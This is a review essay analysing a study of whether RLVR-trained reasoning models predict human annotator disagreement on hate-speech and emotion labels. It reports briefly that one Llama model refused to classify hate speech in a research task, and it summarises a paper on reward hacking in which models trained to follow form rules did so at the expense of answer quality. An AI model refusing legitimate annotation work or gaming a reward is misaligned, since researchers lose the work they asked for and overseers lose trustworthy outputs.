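Ni and colleagues intended their design to support a causal claim. They argue that three factors might distort the comparison: model size, the presence of examples, and the choice between stated and sampled distributions. If most of the reasoning models had been large, for example, an effect of size could have looked like an effect of reasoning. They therefore tested every reasoning setting in combination with every value of the other factors. The effect they want to estimate is

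average of [Y(r, x₁, x₂, x₃) − Y(r′, x₁, x₂, x₃)]

where Y is the quality of the prediction, r and r′ are two reasoning settings, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the form of prediction, the use of examples and the model size. Each comparison changes r while holding the three x's fixed.

They also paired models that share a base model, so both models in a pair should have learned much the same about people's opinions from their pretraining text. Both received the same annotation guidelines. When they split the results by model size and by whether examples were given, no statistically significant result contradicted the overall pattern. Their comparison of RLHF models with and without a chain of thought is even stronger, because the model stays the same.

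This design deals well with the three factors it covers, but any other consistent difference between a reasoning model and its partner remains part of the estimated effect, however many combinations the researchers test. The paired models differ in their training data, prompts and output randomness, and often in whether they had preference training. The formula therefore measures the effect of replacing an RLHF model and its prompt with a reasoning model and its prompt. This helps someone choose between the two for annotation, but it does not isolate the effect of RLVR.

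The first version of *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (2025) defined RLHF models as those with human-feedback training "but without test-time scaling on RLVR". Test-time scaling means spending more computation on an answer, here by writing a long chain of thought. On this definition, the labels mainly describe how the models produce their answers, and the abstract's phrase "RLVR-style reasoning" is a fair name for what the RLVR models do. The labels are less suited to supporting the paper's suggestion that optimisation on verifiable answers may have harmed the models, because that is a claim about training.

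### How the models were trained

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1, trained the distilled models. Its researchers took an intermediate version of R1, sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. They added examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, which brought the total to 804,745 examples. Mathematics and code account for 75% of these, and general tasks for 22%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on all of them for two or three passes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, likewise describes the distilled models as a transfer of R1's outputs "rather than running RL directly on smaller policies".

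The reasoning models from 8B to 70B were therefore not rewarded for their own answers at this stage, so the odds formula for reinforcement learning does not apply to them. They may still have copied their teacher's tendency to treat questions as having one answer, particularly since the reasoning examples included only responses that had passed a check. But training on a lot of mathematics and code could also have weakened their handling of social judgements, and distillation may narrow a model's answers even when the teacher lacks that tendency.

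The 8B, 14B and 32B versions also differ from their partners because they started from base models and never went through preference tuning. If they predict disagreement less well, the lack of preference tuning may be the reason. The 70B version started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the RLHF model it is paired with, so this is the only pair in which one model is a further-trained copy of the other.

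At 8B, the labels are misleading because the "RLHF" model had direct RLVR, while the "RLVR" model had only imitated R1. Ni and colleagues used Tülu 3.1 as the RLHF model because Meta's own version of Llama at that size refused to classify hate speech. *Welcome to Open Instruct*, a guide to Ai2's training software, lists Tülu 3.1 among the institute's final RLVR models. Ai2, which developed Tülu, trained the model with SFT and DPO, then with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. The training data listed in *Tülu 3* (2024), the report on its predecessor, covers mathematics problems and instructions whose constraints a program can check.

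DeepSeek-V3, the largest RLHF model, was also trained with mixed rewards. Its reinforcement learning combined rule-based and model-based rewards for different kinds of problem, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the developers used V3's own judgements, combined by voting, for open-ended questions. It also reports that distillation from R1 raised the earlier V2.5 model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6% to 83.2% and almost doubled its average response length. V3's training therefore probably drew on R1-style reasoning as well.

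R1 went through several stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the same collection of about 800,000 examples that it used for distillation.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, with verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and, in the last 400 steps, preference-based rewards for general requests.

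The preference stage was short, but over the second round, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to a reference response, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. The reward model for helpfulness had learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that V3 had compared, so part of the "human" feedback came from a language model. V3 and R1 thus share a base model and received both kinds of reward, in different proportions.

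### Differences in prompts and settings

The RLHF models that used a chain of thought received an instruction that the reasoning models did not. In the published example, for a Gab label, the instruction is to write careful reasoning "focusing on the clarity or ambiguity of the post's content". The reasoning models received the prompt used for immediate answers, which ends with an instruction to give only the percentage, without explanations. They still wrote their usual chain of thought before answering.

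Both kinds of model were told elsewhere in their prompts that ambiguous posts may divide annotators, but only the RLHF models had to discuss ambiguity before answering. That requirement probably makes a model hedge more, and hedged answers score better on the contested set. Ni and colleagues' reading of the models' reasoning suggests that the two kinds of model concentrate on different parts of the instructions, and the extra line may account for some of this difference. A researcher could test how much by adding the same line to the reasoning models' prompt, or by letting the RLHF models reason freely.

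The settings for randomness also differed. For stated distributions, the RLHF models ran at temperature 0, where a model gives its most likely output, and the reasoning models ran at 0.6, apparently with one response per item. A single random draw adds noise to the stated share, which tends to increase the average distance. Ni and colleagues had a good reason to use 0.6, which DeepSeek recommends because its long-reasoning models tend to repeat themselves without randomness. Averaging several stated shares for each item would have reduced the noise but required more computation.

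DeepSeek also advises against putting worked examples in R1's prompt because it found that doing so "consistently degrades its performance". Half of the comparisons included such examples, but this probably does not explain the reasoning models' deficit. On contested items, examples increased the reasoning models' average error from 0.246 to 0.264, which is a smaller increase than for RLHF models with a chain of thought, whose error rose from 0.211 to 0.238.

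### The pairs compared one at a time

The five pairs have different histories, so looking at them separately is more informative than an overall win rate, which treats them as repetitions of the same experiment. The table below gives the average distance on contested items for stated distributions, over all five datasets with and without examples. The last two columns count how often the reasoning model beat its partner with a chain of thought, out of ten comparisons.

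| Size | RLHF, immediate answer | RLHF, chain of thought | Reasoning model | Wins on contested distance | Wins on variance correlation, random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.231 | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0 | 7 |
| 14B | 0.267 | 0.247 | 0.258 | 4 | 8 |
| 32B | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.278 | 1 | 7 |
| 70B | 0.275 | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0 | 2 |
| 671B | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.227 | 6 | 2 |

The 671B pair includes R1, the only reasoning model that DeepSeek trained directly with RLVR. On contested items, R1 beat V3 with a chain of thought in 6 of 10 comparisons. R1 was the best of the three settings in 5 of those 10, while the distilled models were best in only 4 of their 40. Together, these are the nine wins behind the 18% figure.

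R1's advantage is too small and uneven to show that RLVR helps. Without examples, the two models had nearly the same average distance, 0.217 for R1 and 0.214 for V3. With examples, R1 did better, at 0.238 against V3's 0.263, largely because V3 did badly on negative emotions. Still, if verifiable rewards directly damaged a model's ability to state how people's labels split, R1 should be the clearest case. Its training could take it far from where it began, because DeepSeek set the penalty weight β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps. But the later fine-tuning and preference rewards may have partly repaired any damage, and a larger model may be more robust to it.

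R1 did less well on variance correlation, scoring lower than V3 with a chain of thought in eight of ten comparisons, including all five without examples. On the Reddit comments about negative emotion, the correlations were 0.206 for R1 and 0.246 for V3. R1 stated the split on contested items about as accurately as V3, but it was usually somewhat worse at recognising which items in the random set were contested. This partly supports Ni and colleagues' conclusion from the largest pair, though on a different measure from the one they emphasise.

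The 70B pair provides the strongest evidence that reasoning training can do harm. The distilled model was further from the human shares than Llama with a chain of thought in all ten contested-item comparisons, and it had a lower variance correlation in eight. The distilled model started from Llama, so the two differ only in the prompt, the temperature and the distilled model's training to imitate R1's text. However, the distilled model beat Llama's immediate answers in seven of the ten comparisons, so the training had evidently not removed its ability to predict a split. Llama improved much more over its immediate answers when it wrote about ambiguity first.

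At 8B, Tülu, the supposed RLHF model, won all ten contested-item comparisons, but it was also the model in the pair with its own RLVR stage. A modest amount of RLVR after preference training evidently does not prevent a model from stating balanced shares when its prompt encourages it to. The reasoning model had the higher variance correlation in seven of the ten comparisons, so the two measures favor different models at 8B, as they do at 14B and 32B.

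Ni and colleagues conclude that the effect is consistent across sizes because no result at any single size significantly contradicts the overall finding. But with ten related comparisons at each size, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Size is also confounded with training history, because the largest reasoning model, R1, is the only one that did not learn by distillation. If R1 does better than the smaller reasoning models, this could be because it is larger or because it was trained with RLVR directly.

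The results therefore support a narrower claim than the abstract's statement that RLVR-style reasoning degrades the modelling of disagreement. On contested items, models distilled from R1 gave less accurate label shares than preference-tuned models prompted to reason about ambiguity. In the only pair with direct, large-scale RLVR, the RLVR model did no worse on distance but somewhat worse on variance correlation. A better test of RLVR would have included R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3-Base using only rule-based rewards, with no preference training or prior SFT. Comparing it with V3-Base would leave verifiable rewards as the main difference between the two models.

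## Which parts of the instructions the models follow

R1 and V3 received the same annotation guideline and request to consider why annotators might disagree. Ni and colleagues read the reasoning each model wrote before answering, to find out why their predictions diverged. R1's reasoning usually applied the guideline as if every annotator would apply it the same way, while V3's discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. This contrast is consistent with R1 treating each post as having one correct answer, but it rests on about 40 posts, and several of the published examples do not fit it.

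### The reasoning of R1 and V3

Ni and colleagues examined 20 Gab posts on which annotators were closely divided and 20 on which they were unanimous, focusing on posts where the two models' predictions differed most. In 85% of cases, R1 reasoned as if everyone would apply the guideline objectively and in the same way. If a post contained no slurs, profanity or other offensive language, R1 typically assumed that everyone would label it "not hate speech". V3 was more likely to go beyond the guideline and consider readers who would see the post differently. V3's prediction also had the higher variance in 87.5% of cases, meaning that it was closer to an even split. The paper reports similar results for Reddit comments about positive emotion but gives no counts.

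Their explanation is that training on mathematics and code led R1 to focus on the more objective parts of a prompt. But R1 may have followed the rest too. Under the passage about disagreement, the model should also expect little of it when a post is "obviously not hate speech". A model that classifies a post as obviously harmless and therefore predicts agreement has followed that passage. If that prediction is wrong, the model has treated its own judgment of what is obvious as one that everyone shares.

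### Two posts about "the left"

Two of the published examples mention "the left". In one, the writer enjoys watching the left "freak out" over a Supreme Court justice's retirement. Ni and colleagues use this post to illustrate R1's tendency to predict full agreement when it finds no explicit abuse. In the other, the writer claims that technology companies met secretly to steal the 2018 election and that the left is desperate to win the midterms. R1 did not treat the left as a protected group. V3 generated the argument that people who identify with the left might find the post offensive.

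R1's argument is that the guideline protects characteristics such as race, gender and religion but does not list political affiliation, and that the post contains no slur or call for violence, so annotators will agree it is not hate speech. This follows only if annotators agree on each earlier step. The list ends with "other protected characteristics", which some people might take to include political beliefs. The guideline also covers offensive language whether or not it targets a group, so an annotator who took offence could call the post hateful without deciding who is protected. V3's answer may therefore reflect a looser reading of the guideline rather than a departure from it.

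Annotators sometimes label attacks on political groups as hate speech. For the post that calls liberals animals, 75% did so. Another worked example in the prompts says the left is about to be sent to Guantánamo Bay for treason, and every annotator labelled it hate speech, although it also contains profanity. A model that ruled out hate speech whenever the target was political would get both posts wrong.

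This doesn't show that V3 was right about the two posts above, because Ni and colleagues do not report how annotators labelled them or what shares the models predicted. If no annotator considered the Supreme Court post hateful, R1's forecast of agreement was better.

### Examples that do not fit the contrast

V3 and the other RLHF models also tended to give higher hate-speech scores to posts with exclamation marks or words in capitals. No annotator called the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, but an RLHF model predicted that 60% would, and its reasoning counterpart predicted 30%. The post about the stolen election is mostly in capitals and opens with "BREAKING!", so its typography may have influenced V3's prediction as much as any allowance for left-wing readers.

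The reasoning models were sometimes better at recognising hostility without explicit vulgarity. The writer of one post mockingly misspells "Muslim" and "Islamophobe" and complains about being suspended from Twitter. The human share was 75%. A reasoning model predicted 70%, and its RLHF counterpart predicted 30%. If reasoning models only checked posts for forbidden words, one would expect the opposite.

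Reasoning models were more likely than RLHF models to give high hate-speech scores to posts that opposed abortion or environmentalism or expressed patriotic or generally conservative views. Human annotators mostly agreed that these posts were not hate speech. Nothing in the guideline suggests that they are, so strict adherence to it doesn't explain this error either.

V3's higher variance on this sample also looks more like general hedging than an ability to predict which readers would object. If V3 had the higher variance on all but five of the 40 posts, it predicted more disagreement than R1 on at least 15 of the 20 unanimous ones. A model with that ability should predict more disagreement on contested posts and less on unanimous ones.

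The two models were equally accurate across the full set of contested Gab posts. Without worked examples, the average error was 0.206 for R1 and 0.207 for V3 with a chain of thought. Ni and colleagues suggest that V3's higher variance helps explain why RLHF models do better on contested items, but V3 had no such advantage over R1 on this dataset.

### Limits of the transcript analysis

Choosing the posts where the predictions diverged most is a sensible way to find differences, but it can't show how common they are. R1 and V3 may reason similarly about most posts. The analysis also covers only the largest pair of models. The distilled models, which accounted for most of the reasoning models' deficit on contested items, may behave differently.

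V3 may discuss possible readings at greater length partly because its prompt has an extra line about ambiguity, although Ni and colleagues describe the two models' prompts as identical. Whether a passage "assumes" that annotators are alike is also a matter of judgement, and the paper doesn't report a second reader or a measure of agreement between readers.

The reasoning text also may not reveal what determined the prediction. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) gave five Qwen3 models simple rules such as "no commas", with reasoning switched on, and used a separate model to score how closely the reasoning text engaged with each rule. The score barely predicted whether the answer obeyed the rule. The correlation was about 0.02 for rules that require planning, such as keeping to a structure, about −0.05 for rules about exact form, and 0.15 for the remaining rules.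 The score measures the reasoning's relevance, not its quality, so it could miss useful thinking. Still, a model can evidently discuss an instruction at length without acting on it, so V3's remarks about left-wing readers are weak evidence that considering those readers affected its forecast.

### Ignoring a request or giving it less weight

The request to consider disagreement might have no effect on R1's predictions, or it might have some effect that the guideline usually outweighs. The reasoning text can look the same in both cases, because something can affect a model's predictions without appearing in its reasoning text.

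In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found that models often fail to mention conflicts they can recognise. They gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, and then set an ordinary task, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When they carried out the task, half of their responses did not mention it. Of the answers that appeared to be compromises, 35% leaned towards one role. R1 might therefore be able to describe differing readers if asked, even though it did not mention them.

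Changing the prompt would be more informative than reading more transcripts:

| Change to the prompt | If R1 ignores the request | If R1 gives the guideline more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the request to consider disagreement | Stated shares barely change | Stated shares become more one-sided |
| Put the request before the guideline | Stated shares barely change | Shares on contested posts may move closer to even |
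| Remove the guideline | Shares stay one-sided if R1 substitutes its own definition | Shares on contested posts move closer to even |

A researcher should test the same prompt changes on V3, because removing a definition could make any model less certain. The test should also include posts on which all annotators agreed, to distinguish better recognition of disagreement from more hedging. Ni and colleagues did not vary the prompt in these ways.

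The order of instructions could well matter. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different naming styles for the same field. When both appeared in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. The guideline comes first in the prompt for Gab posts, but it also came first for V3, so order alone can't explain the difference between the models. Reasoning doesn't generally strengthen the preference for the first instruction either. Switching reasoning on weakened that preference in all five Qwen 3 models, from 85% to 72% in the 14-billion-parameter version. The instructions in Ni and colleagues' prompt are also compatible, so a model doesn't have to choose between them.

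A third possibility is that R1 follows the instruction but its reasoning leaves out the annotators who would disagree. Naming the annotator groups in the prompt would test this. The prompt could state that some annotators identify with the left, or ask whether all of them would count political affiliation as a protected characteristic. If R1 then predicted more disagreement on the posts that had divided people, that would mean it can predict these annotators' answers but doesn't consider them unless prompted.

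### Tests of instruction following in reasoning models

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning makes models worse at following instructions in general. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, and ComplexBench, which combines several requirements that depend on one another. Asking a model to reason step by step lowered its IFEval score in all but one case. Llama-3-8B's score, for example, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning often led models to focus on an answer's content and neglect simple requirements such as a word limit, or to add helpful material that broke a rule.

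In their comparison, V3 scored 85.2% on IFEval and R1 scored 83.3%. On ComplexBench, V3 scored 71.2% and R1 71.1%. These differences are too small to suggest that R1 is generally poor at following instructions. If it doesn't follow the request to consider disagreement, the cause is probably more specific.

Senthil Kumar compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and found similarly small average effects. Reasoning lowered the share of IFEval prompts answered correctly by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Reasoning made the models better at following rules about overall structure and worse at following rules about exact wording or punctuation. Four Hunyuan models showed the same pattern, although reasoning improved the overall scores of three and left the fourth's unchanged. A model's average score can therefore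 stay about the same while the instructions it follows change, and the same could be true of R1 and V3.

Scores are much lower when the rules accompany difficult mathematics. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, added rules about length, language, format or wording to 420 mathematics problems and tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every rule in only 50.7% of its responses. They also trained models, which tests the training method more directly. Qwen2.5-7B initially satisfied all the rules 16.0% of the time. Fine-tuning it on another model's reasoning reduced the rate to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers (RLVR), without that fine-tuning, reduced it to 10.5%, or 14.5% when the reward also encouraged the model to mark off its reasoning. Imitation therefore did more harm than RLVR in this case, and four of Ni and colleagues'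 five reasoning models learned by imitation. The differences were much smaller and less consistent for versions of Qwen already specialised in mathematics.

Training on mathematics does not always reduce instruction following. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RLVR on mathematics. Its average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded fell by 9.8 points. The model consistently succeeded or consistently failed on more prompts than before. The average may have changed differently from that of Fu and colleagues because Wei and colleagues used ordinary requests instead of mathematics problems. They ran each training setting only once.

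Repeating the rules at the end of the chain of thought can restore some of the lost compliance. When Fu and colleagues did this, Qwen3-32B satisfied all the rules in 59.3% of responses instead of 43.8%, but its mathematical accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A researcher could likewise repeat the request to consider disagreement after R1 has reasoned about a post. An instruction about how to reason might work less well. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the language, format and length of the reasoning itself, and no model, including R1, complied in more than 25% of its reasoning texts. Adding V3's line about ambiguity to R1's prompt might therefore not make R1 discuss ambiguity.

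These tests bear only indirectly on how models treat diverse annotators. A program can check whether a response contains commas, but it can't check from the response alone whether the model has adequately taken left-wing readers into account. More fundamentally, the guideline in the Gab prompt is evidence about what annotators were told, and the model has to predict how they applied it, whereas the rules in IFEval apply to the model's own answer. A model could satisfy all of those rules and still make predictions as if every annotator interpreted "offensive language" the same way.

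The closest parallel is training in which a checkable rule competes with a request that is harder to score. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for following rules about the form of a response. Across five model settings, average compliance rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the quality of the answers, as rated by another language model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The models had learned to follow the rules at the expense of answering the question well. R1 may similarly favour the explicit criteria in a guideline over a vaguer request to think about people. But Yoon and colleagues rewarded compliance directly, whereas this explanation for R1 requires a preference for explicit criteria to carry over from mathematics and code to judgements about hate speech.

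## Experiments that change the reasoning and keep the model fixed

Removing or replacing a model's reasoning text shows more about how the reasoning affects its answers than reading the text does. Because the model stays the same, this also separates the effect of reasoning from that of training. In one experiment, most of the seven reasoning models tested came closer to people's label distributions after reasoning. In another, reasoning made answers more one-sided in models that had no special training to reason. Both results can hold if the scoring method makes answers look too evenly split before reasoning, because more one-sided answers would then be closer to people's labels on items where most people agree.

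### Seven models before and after reasoning

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled every item. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced the dataset. In two of its three parts, SNLI and MNLI, people read a context and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For example, one context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. Fifty people chose "correct" for the statement that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute", and 50 chose "neither". In the third part, αNLI, people choose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end.

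Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Some of these items turned out not to be very contested. For example, three of the five had said that a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, but 93 of 100 new annotators chose "neither". The new annotations changed the majority label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

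Chen and colleagues asked each model to choose one lettered option. They then read the score the model assigned to each letter as the first token of its answer, and converted the scores into shares. This gives a distribution without repeated sampling, but it describes the model's own choice, since the prompt doesn't mention annotators. They measured the shares once with the model prevented from thinking and once after it had reasoned in full.

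They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the shares with people's. This measure averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 when they have no label in common.

| Model | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.093 → 0.080 | 0.144 → 0.119 | 0.108 → 0.084 |
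| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.082 → 0.077 | 0.133 → 0.123 | 0.098 → 0.091 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.080 → 0.072 | 0.127 → 0.115 | 0.094 → 0.081 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 0.088 → 0.082 | 0.133 → 0.122 | 0.107 → 0.087 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 0.082 → 0.077 | 0.134 → 0.120 | 0.099 → 0.088 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.124 → 0.127 | 0.098 → 0.095 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.095 → 0.077 | 0.145 → 0.119 | 0.112 → 0.080 |

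Divergence from people's labels fell in 19 of the 21 cases and rose only for Seed on MNLI and SNLI. Reasoning also made every model more accurate on SNLI and αNLI, but it made five of the seven less accurate on MNLI. Qwen's MNLI accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% while its divergence also fell, so a model can choose the majority label less often and still come closer to the human distribution on average.

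### Why lower divergence may not mean better predictions of disagreement

Before the models reasoned, their shares were close to even, largely because Chen and colleagues computed them by dividing each letter's score by the sum of the scores. Scores of 20, 16 and 14, for example, become 40%, 32% and 28%. Softmax, the usual conversion, turns them into about 98%, 2% and 0.2%, which is how often the model would choose each letter under ordinary sampling. Chen and colleagues avoided softmax because it magnifies differences exponentially and so changes how spread out the distribution looks.

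Before reasoning, the seven models' label shares were little or no closer to the human shares than equal probabilities for every label. The models' average divergence was 0.085 on MNLI, 0.134 on SNLI and 0.102 on αNLI. Nie and colleagues scored equal probabilities using the square root of the divergence, and squaring their averages gives roughly 0.09, 0.15 and 0.10. (Chen and colleagues' appendix also defines the measure with a square root, but their values fit the version without one.) A second panel of 100 people came much closer to the first, at around 0.005 or less.

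When a model's shares start out nearly even, almost any increase in decisiveness will reduce the average divergence if the model usually favours the right label. An invented example with two labels shows that this can happen even as predictions for contested items get worse:

| Human split | Divergence if the model gives 50/50 | Divergence if the model gives 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.216 | 0.036 |
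| 60/40 | 0.005 | 0.063 |
| Average | 0.110 | 0.050 |

Chen and colleagues found that the improvement was spread across most items. But they did not report results for contested items separately, or use softmax to repeat the comparison between predictions before and after reasoning. With softmax, reasoning might well have increased the divergence by turning a moderately confident prediction into a nearly certain one.

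A reasoning model made to answer immediately is also an unnatural baseline. Developers train most of these models to write a long chain of thought before every answer, so their immediate answers may be unusually poor. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b chose the majority label on only 43.7% of MNLI items, while always giving the most common label would have scored about 46%, according to Nie and colleagues' figures. Some of the improvement with reasoning may therefore come from using the model as its developers intended, and the improvement doesn't show that reasoning models beat ordinary models that answer immediately.

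### Giving one model another model's reasoning

Chen and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning written by every other model, which produced 49 combinations of answering model and reasoning text. Divergence fell in nearly all of them, so a model could benefit from reasoning it had not written.

To separate the two influences, they used analysis of variance, which treats each result as a sum:

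result = overall average + effect of the answering model + effect of the reasoning text + remainder

Chen and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation among the 49 results the reasoning text and the answering model each account for. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounts for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy. The answering model accounts for 83.3% of the variation in divergence, compared with only 8.7% for the reasoning text. It also accounts for 71.1% of the variation in how well the models rank the labels from most to least popular. They conclude that the reasoning determines which answer comes first, while the model's existing tendencies determine how it distributes probability among the options.

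The result for accuracy is less surprising given that the reasoning usually ends by naming an answer, which a second model only has to repeat. One example from GLM includes the phrase "A must be the correct choice".

Reasoning could still have a large effect on divergence despite this result. If every reasoning text lowered divergence by the same amount, the overall average would fall, but the texts would account for none of the variation. The 83% figure is about why some combinations did better than others, and on MNLI the seven models differed by only about 0.01 after reading their own reasoning.

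Converting scores to percentages could also inflate the share of variation attributed to the answering model. If one model's scores are all 20 points higher than another's, the two models have the same chance of choosing each letter, but the first model's percentages are more even. Scores of 20, 16 and 14 become 40%, 32% and 28%, while scores of 40, 36 and 34 become 36%, 33% and 31%. Softmax does not have this problem. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on MNLI with a softmax adjusted to give flatter percentages, the answering model still accounted for 77.1% of the variation in divergence and the reasoning text for 13.3%. The conversion therefore does not explain the overall pattern, at least on MNLI.

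### Cutting the reasoning at ten points

To find out when the reasoning takes effect, Chen and colleagues divided each reasoning text into ten parts of similar length, usually at the ends of sentences. They showed the models progressively more of the text and asked for an answer each time. The table gives the percentage of variation that the reasoning text accounts for.

| Reasoning shown | Accuracy: MNLI | Accuracy: SNLI | Accuracy: αNLI | Divergence: MNLI | Divergence: SNLI | Divergence: αNLI |
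|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 32.4 | 41.7 | 4.2 | 16.6 | 10.4 |
| 80% | 38.3 | 33.2 | 76.2 | 7.0 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| 90% | 65.2 | 43.9 | 83.5 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| 100% | 99.5 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 8.7 | 22.2 | 15.2 |

The last tenth of the reasoning text makes a large difference to accuracy, especially on SNLI, where the text's share of the variation more than doubles. This would be expected if the models mostly follow the concluding statement. The text's share of the variation in divergence grows slowly and never exceeds a quarter. Chen and colleagues also attribute the pattern to how the reasoning ends, but did not test this by changing the format. Deleting only the sentences that state the answer would show whether the rest of the reasoning can produce a more balanced distribution.

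### How these results fit with the direct comparison

Ni and colleagues found that reasoning models stated label shares less accurately on contested items than preference-tuned models that used a chain of thought. Chen and colleagues compared each reasoning model's answers after reasoning with its own immediate answers, so both results can hold. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B appear in both studies, and each could improve with reasoning but still do worse than its preference-tuned counterpart.

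The tasks also differ. Careful reasoning can often establish whether a statement follows from a text, but it is less likely to show how strangers will react to an insult. Ni and colleagues also relied mainly on stated distributions, whereas Chen and colleagues used scores for the models' own choices. Those scores can be one-sided even when a stated distribution is not.

Ni and colleagues compared preference-tuned models with and without a chain of thought, and their results agree with Chen and colleagues'. Reasoning usually brought the models' stated shares closer to people's on contested items, although the prompt also told the models to discuss ambiguity. This suggests that the reasoning models' deficit comes from how they reason, or from their training, rather than from reasoning itself.

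### Reasoning can narrow a model's answers

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how a chain of thought changes the spread of a model's judgements. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B score chatbot replies or choose between two of them, and used softmax to get the probability of each possible judgement. Reasoning reduced the spread in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and type of judgement. When GPT-4o scored single replies from the RewardBench dataset, reasoning lowered the standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

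Neither model is a reasoning model, so a chain of thought can narrow answers even without training for long reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model commits to the line of reasoning it has just written. They used only one reasoning text for each judgement. If a model concludes "yes" on six attempts and "no" on four, its answer may look almost certain after each attempt even though its answers differ across attempts.

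Reasoning narrowed the models' distributions but barely changed how close they were to people's. Wang and colleagues measured this closeness on comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move along the scale, and how far, to make two distributions match. When GPT-4o scored two replies together, the distance from people's preferences was 0.220 with reasoning and 0.215 without. Across both models and all types of judgement, reasoning changed the distance by at most 0.015, sometimes for the better. But when GPT-4o scored replies together, its spread matched human disagreement slightly less well with reasoning. Its correlation with the spread of human judgements was 0.19, compared with 0.27 without reasoning.

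Narrower judgements often made the models less accurate at identifying the better reply. When Wang and colleagues used average scores, the models did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. However, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that turning on a Qwen 3 4B model's thinking mode made its judgements less sensitive to every bias tested, including the order of the replies. A model that is less sensitive to these biases can still understate disagreement.

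More recent reasoning models also vary less than people do. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another, such as heavier traffic after an accident. They collected 25 to 30 human ratings for each of 210 items. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated every item 30 times. The models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's and were rarely near the middle of the scale. A new group of people reproduced the original spread of human ratings on a sample of 30 items.

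This does not show that reasoning caused the narrowness, because Kamath and colleagues did not test the eight models with reasoning switched off. In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 returned no reasoning text and still gave almost the same rating every time, though the researchers are unsure how much that result means. The researchers also asked the models for their own estimates rather than asking them to predict how people's ratings would vary.

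### Considering alternatives improves confidence

Whether reasoning makes a model overconfident depends partly on the form of the reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on factual and multiple-choice questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published figures for QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on are identical, so up to six comparisons may contain a copying error. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as their reasoning progressed, while the non-reasoning models' calibration did not.

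Exploring other answers was the part of the reasoning that improved calibration most. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a calibration error of 0.042 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Yoon and colleagues removed the passages in which the model considered alternatives or went back on earlier steps, leaving a direct argument for the final answer. The error rose to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing the passages in which the model assessed its own confidence had much less effect.

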